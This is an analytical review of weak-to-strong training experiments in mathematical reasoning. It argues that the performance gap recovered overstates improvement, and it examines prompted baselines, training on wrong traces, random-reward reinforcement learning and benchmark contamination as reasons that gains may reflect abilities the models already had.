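A strong model's gain can be far too large to be due to chance and still come mostly from abilities it had before training. The performance gap recovered (PGR) can't show this, because it measures improvement over the weak supervisor's score, not over the strong model's score before training. To find out what the weak data added, researchers need the strong model's score before training, with and without examples in its prompt, and its score after training on data with little or no information about the right answers.

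### A positive result after a loss

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the long reasoning traces of smaller models. Before training, it solved 60.2% of MATH500. After training on all the traces of a 0.5B supervisor, it solved 52.0%, a loss of 41 questions. Their measure works like PGR, with the student after reinforcement learning as the ceiling, and it still comes out positive:

(52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2) = 41.25%

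This is because the supervisor scored only 32.2%. On the same scale, the student would have recovered 58% of the gap without any training.

Starting from the untrained student's score changes some of the results a lot and others hardly at all:

| Student, supervisor and traces | MATH500 score | Gap recovered, from supervisor | Gap recovered, from untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, 0.5B, all | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
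| Math-7B, 0.5B, correct only | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Math-7B, 1.5B, all | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| Math-7B, 1.5B, correct only | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| 14B, 7B, all | 80.0 | 79% | 97% |

The 1.5B supervisor scored almost the same as the untrained student, so it makes little difference which of the two scores the gain is measured from. The 7B supervisor scored well above its untrained student, so PGR, which is measured from the supervisor's score, understates how much that student improved. PGR therefore overstates improvement most when the supervisor is much weaker than the untrained student.

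After training on the 0.5B supervisor's traces, the student did worse on OlympiadBench (16.3%, down from 25.6%) as well as on MATH500, but its Minerva score rose from 13.6% to 26.8%. Its average over five tests went up by about one point.

### Four examples in the prompt

Llama2-70b, the student in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, scored very poorly before training unless its prompt contained worked examples. These are its GSM8K scores, with Gemma-2b as the supervisor:

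| Llama2-70b | GSM8K | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.36 | −27% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 18.35 | −15% |
| Naive weak fine-tuning | 29.04 | 8% |
| Four weak examples, picked at random | 56.48 | 67% |
| Best fine-tuned student of the first stage | 60.12 | 75% |
| Four weak examples, carefully selected | 64.06 | 83% |
| Both stages, with DPO | 64.52 | 84% |
| Strong ceiling | 71.95 | 100% |

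The best first-stage student scored 42 points higher than the untrained model did with no examples. Putting four of Gemma-2b's unchecked solutions in the prompt accounted for 38 of those points, and filtering and fine-tuning added fewer than four.

Choosing better examples for the prompt raised the score more than the first stage of training did. With four carefully selected weak solutions in the prompt, the model reached 64.06% without fine-tuning, six questions short of the full two-stage method. Fine-tuning on filtered solutions that the model wrote with this prompt raised the score to 64.75%. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they selected the examples, though they describe the choice as non-trivial in a weak-to-strong setting. If they compared prompts by test score, the 64.06% baseline is somewhat too high. It still shows that the model could solve these problems without training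 on thousands of weak solutions.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with official and independent results. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting, which requires no training. Naive weak fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's solutions scores 27 points below prompting. The best first-stage student beats prompting by less than four points, and only when the prompt uses randomly picked examples.

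The strong model could probably have made most of the student's corrections before any training. The supervisor, Gemma-2b, solved 332 of the 1,319 test problems and the prompted strong model solved 745, so the prompted model got at least 413 problems right that the supervisor got wrong. The best first-stage student solved 793, so it corrected at least 461 of the supervisor's errors. To confirm the overlap, researchers would have to check which of those errors the prompted model already avoided.

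It's harder to tell how much of the jump from 18% to 56% came from format and how much from mathematics. In the tests without examples, a second prompt ending in "The answer is" was used to get the model's final answer, so a missing answer line can't explain the whole jump. But a pretrained model only continues text, and it may follow a question with a poor solution or with something that isn't a solution. Worked examples show it what kind of text should come next, and writing out the steps then helps it calculate. Llama2-70b can't have learned much arithmetic from four short solutions by a model that fails three quarters of the problems. Whether the examples are correct may matter little, since the eight correct ones that Hase and colleagues used worked no better.

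The prompt isn't strictly free of weak data, because Gemma-2b wrote the examples. It does replace 7,000 weak solutions with four.

With the newer Llama3-70b, fine-tuning added even less to what prompting achieved on GSM8K and MATH. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable training. Shi and colleagues report no prompted score for this model, so their paper doesn't show whether their students outperform the same model with a good prompt.

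### Training on wrong traces only

If the traces mostly teach a way of working, those with wrong answers should help too. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training students only on traces whose final answer was wrong:

| MATH500 | Untrained | Wrong only | All | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, 1.5B supervisor | 60.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| 14B, 7B supervisor | 62.2 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
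| 32B, 14B supervisor | 60.4 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 83.8 |

Wrong traces produced about half the gain from correct ones with the 1.5B supervisor and nearly all of it with the 14B supervisor. Over all five tests, the Math-7B student's average rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. (The paper's text describes this as better than training on all the traces, but its table gives 45.6% for those.)

Part of the average gain must come from the student learning to format its answers. The untrained Math-7B student scored 14.1% (28 of 198 questions) on GPQA, a test with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. It probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. After training on wrong traces, it scored 35.9%, and this increase accounts for a third of the gain in the five-test average.

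But a trace with a wrong answer can still contain a lot of correct mathematics. In the problem about sequences of sets, the supervisor found the right formula but got the last digit of one number wrong. Learning the mathematics in such a trace is learning from a weak supervisor, and the experiment doesn't separate this from learning a layout. A control could attach the traces to the wrong questions or shuffle their steps, which would keep the style but destroy most of the mathematics.

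Correct answers also mattered, at least with the weaker supervisor. The Math-7B student solved 44 more MATH500 problems after training on correct traces than on wrong ones. Correctness may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contained different questions and the wrong traces presumably came from harder ones.

### Rewards without information

Reinforcement learning allows a harsher control, because researchers can replace the reward with something that has nothing to do with the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that Yuan and colleagues used as a student. These are the gains on MATH500:

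| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format of the solution only | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that training with correct answers did. If this model's score had risen by 22 points after training on a weak supervisor's labels, the labels might have contributed almost nothing.

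The result doesn't hold for every model. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME exams.

One explanation involves the training method, GRPO, which has the model write several solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The effects of random rewards should cancel out in the long run. But GRPO limits each update, so that a token whose probability has changed by, say, 20% gets no further push in the same direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so the limit only restricts how far it can fall. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this asymmetry, which favours whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in computer code.

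Other researchers dispute this. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study finds the bias too small to provide a learning signal, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributes them to the model's strength instead. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the main effect of random rewards with clipping as a change in entropy, or how widely the model spreads its choices.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also removed the problems. Its prompt told an OLMo-2 model to solve the mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, but random tokens replaced the question and coin tosses decided the rewards. After 500 training steps, the model's accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result, and the same contrast appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.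 Random tokens and random rewards could not have taught a model how to solve a problem, so the gain must have come from abilities it already had, including the ability to present an answer as requested.

Most weak-to-strong experiments in mathematics use ordinary fine-tuning, which has no rewards, so these figures don't carry over directly. They are more relevant to the experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 students with reinforcement learning and found that a random selection of weak labels produced most of the gain that true answers did. A run with coin-toss rewards would have shown how much of that gain came from the labels.

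### Test problems the model may have seen

The Qwen gains may also come from memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5's training data contained some of the benchmarks. In one test, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, models received 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem and had to supply the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 273 of the 500 problems (54.6%), while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 19 (3.8%).

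Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiments on RandomCalculation, a dataset built so that no model could have seen it. Only accurate rewards, not random or incorrect ones, steadily improved the model beyond its starting performance.

A model that can complete a problem's text doesn't necessarily remember the answer, though training data that included the problem may well have included a solution. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also raises the question of why, if the answers were in the training data, the model did badly at first and wrong rewards helped it. The paper hypothesizes that training with wrong rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

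*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its own training data isn't contaminated, since none of its datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses only the training questions, and remembered test problems can still inflate scores. The paper also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar.

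Gupta and Joshi consider the debate open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. They do see agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

Among the weak-to-strong experiments, this casts most doubt on the MATH500 results of Yuan and colleagues, who used the same model and benchmark. Some of the ten points that their student gained from wrong traces could be recall. The reconstruction test gives no such reason to suspect Llama2-70b, but GSM8K and MATH were both released before that model, so its results could also be partly recall. Testing on new or freshly generated problems would be the best way to check.

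### Which models learn from weak rewards

The disagreement between Qwen and Llama results is the starting point of Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They used reinforcement learning with three kinds of weak signal:

- very few problems, as few as eight, with correct answers
- wrong labels, made by replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer
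- no labels, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's answers or for the model's certainty

They did this in mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. Before training, they removed problems that a model solved in all or none of 16 attempts. This filtering requires knowing the correct answers.

Their main measure is reward saturation, the point at which the average training reward first reaches 99% of its maximum. After that, training has little left to reinforce. The table shows how long this took with eight training problems, and how much the MATH500 score had risen by then:

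| Model | Subject of the eight problems | Steps to saturation | MATH500 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 32.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 21.0 |
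| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 9.1 |

Llama reached the maximum reward soonest and gained least, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as a sign that it memorised the eight problems. The pattern is less regular within the Qwen family, where the mathematics model saturated later than the general one and gained more on AMC and a hard science test, but slightly less on MATH500.

Training on eight science questions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gain to reasoning patterns that transfer between subjects. The result is also strong evidence that the training drew out existing ability, because eight science questions can't teach competition mathematics. Given the evidence of contamination, some of that ability may again be memorization.

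With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but Llama got worse in those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Without labels, majority voting helped only the models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer, which maximised agreement. Rewarding models for certainty led to collapse in every setting.

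To explain the failures, the researchers first compared how varied the models' answers were. Llama's were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration wasn't the cause. They then had a judge model assess whether each reasoning trace was faithful, meaning that its steps were consistent with the final answer and sufficient to justify it. In mathematics, many of Llama's right answers came after reasoning that didn't support them.

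Rahman and colleagues conclude that faithfulness before reinforcement learning predicts success, but their detailed results give this only qualified support. In science, nearly all the models' reasoning was faithful, and on graph puzzles Llama and Qwen were about equally faithful. The best model came first in all three subjects only when models were ranked by the variety of their faithful solutions, and the comparison included very few models.

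The Llama models in the comparison were also instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models were not and so had more to gain from learning how to present an answer. A second experiment avoids this problem by preparing copies of a single model, Llama3.2-3B, in different ways. Some copies got extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned copies on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only, before applying the weak rewards.

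Fine-tuning on reasoning traces made the model's reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. Together with the extra pretraining, it gave the best results with all three weak signals. Without the traces, the extra pretraining brought only modest gains, and only with noisy labels. This is evidence that the preparation helped cause the improvement, though it changed more than faithfulness, including the length of the solutions. The traces all ended in correct answers, so the method needed a large amount of good supervision before the weak supervision, and this may not exist for problems that people can't solve.

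### What pretraining has to supply

Yao and colleagues examined the same dependence by testing students from different points in pretraining. They trained each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B to recognise the more helpful or harmless of two replies, using labels from a 1B model in the same family.

Versions of the strong model from early in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their weak supervisor. Later versions did progressively better, then levelled off and fluctuated. The ability to outperform a weak supervisor therefore developed during pretraining and didn't come with the size of the model.

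Their theory describes why a good starting point matters. Near the right solution, training on weak labels pulls the student towards it with a strength of at least

μ × distance² − φ × distance

where φ limits the supervisor's bias and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull. The result is positive as long as the distance is greater than φ / μ. If φ is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the student keeps approaching until it is about 0.2 away, and from there the supervisor's bias can stop it. A student that starts at random begins far outside the region where this holds. In the theory's setting, it fails to learn even from correct labels. The proof guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the right solution, but in simulations it extended to about 50.

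Yao and colleagues also found that a student did better when a simple linear classifier could already extract the relevant concepts from the model's internal states. On harmlessness, this explained about 90% of the variation in performance between versions of Pythia. A close relationship was likely because the students in this experiment were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model. Yao and colleagues tested only preferences between replies and suggest mathematical reasoning for future work.

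### Drawing out ability as the goal

A fair reply is that weak-to-strong training was meant to draw out what a strong model already knows, so proof that the model already had the ability confirms the method's premise. Yang and colleagues treat Llama2-70b's very low score without examples as a sign that it had ability left to draw out.

Weak data may draw out ability the strong model already has, which is a good answer to the complaint that students learned no new mathematics. A prompted baseline is still needed, because a prompt also draws out ability and takes far less compute. The answer also doesn't cover recall of published solutions, which can't help with a problem that nobody has solved. Weak data can also suppress ability, as happened when Llama2-70b was naively trained on Gemma-2b's solutions.

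Prompting doesn't always match training, however. On the harder OlympicArena problems, Llama3-70b solved only 27 of 313 when prompted with four examples from the weak model, compared with 49 after both stages of training. Yang and colleagues don't report its score without examples or any attempt to select better ones, so it may be able to solve more than 27 without training. Still, this is the only comparison in their experiments where training on weak data clearly did better than prompting.
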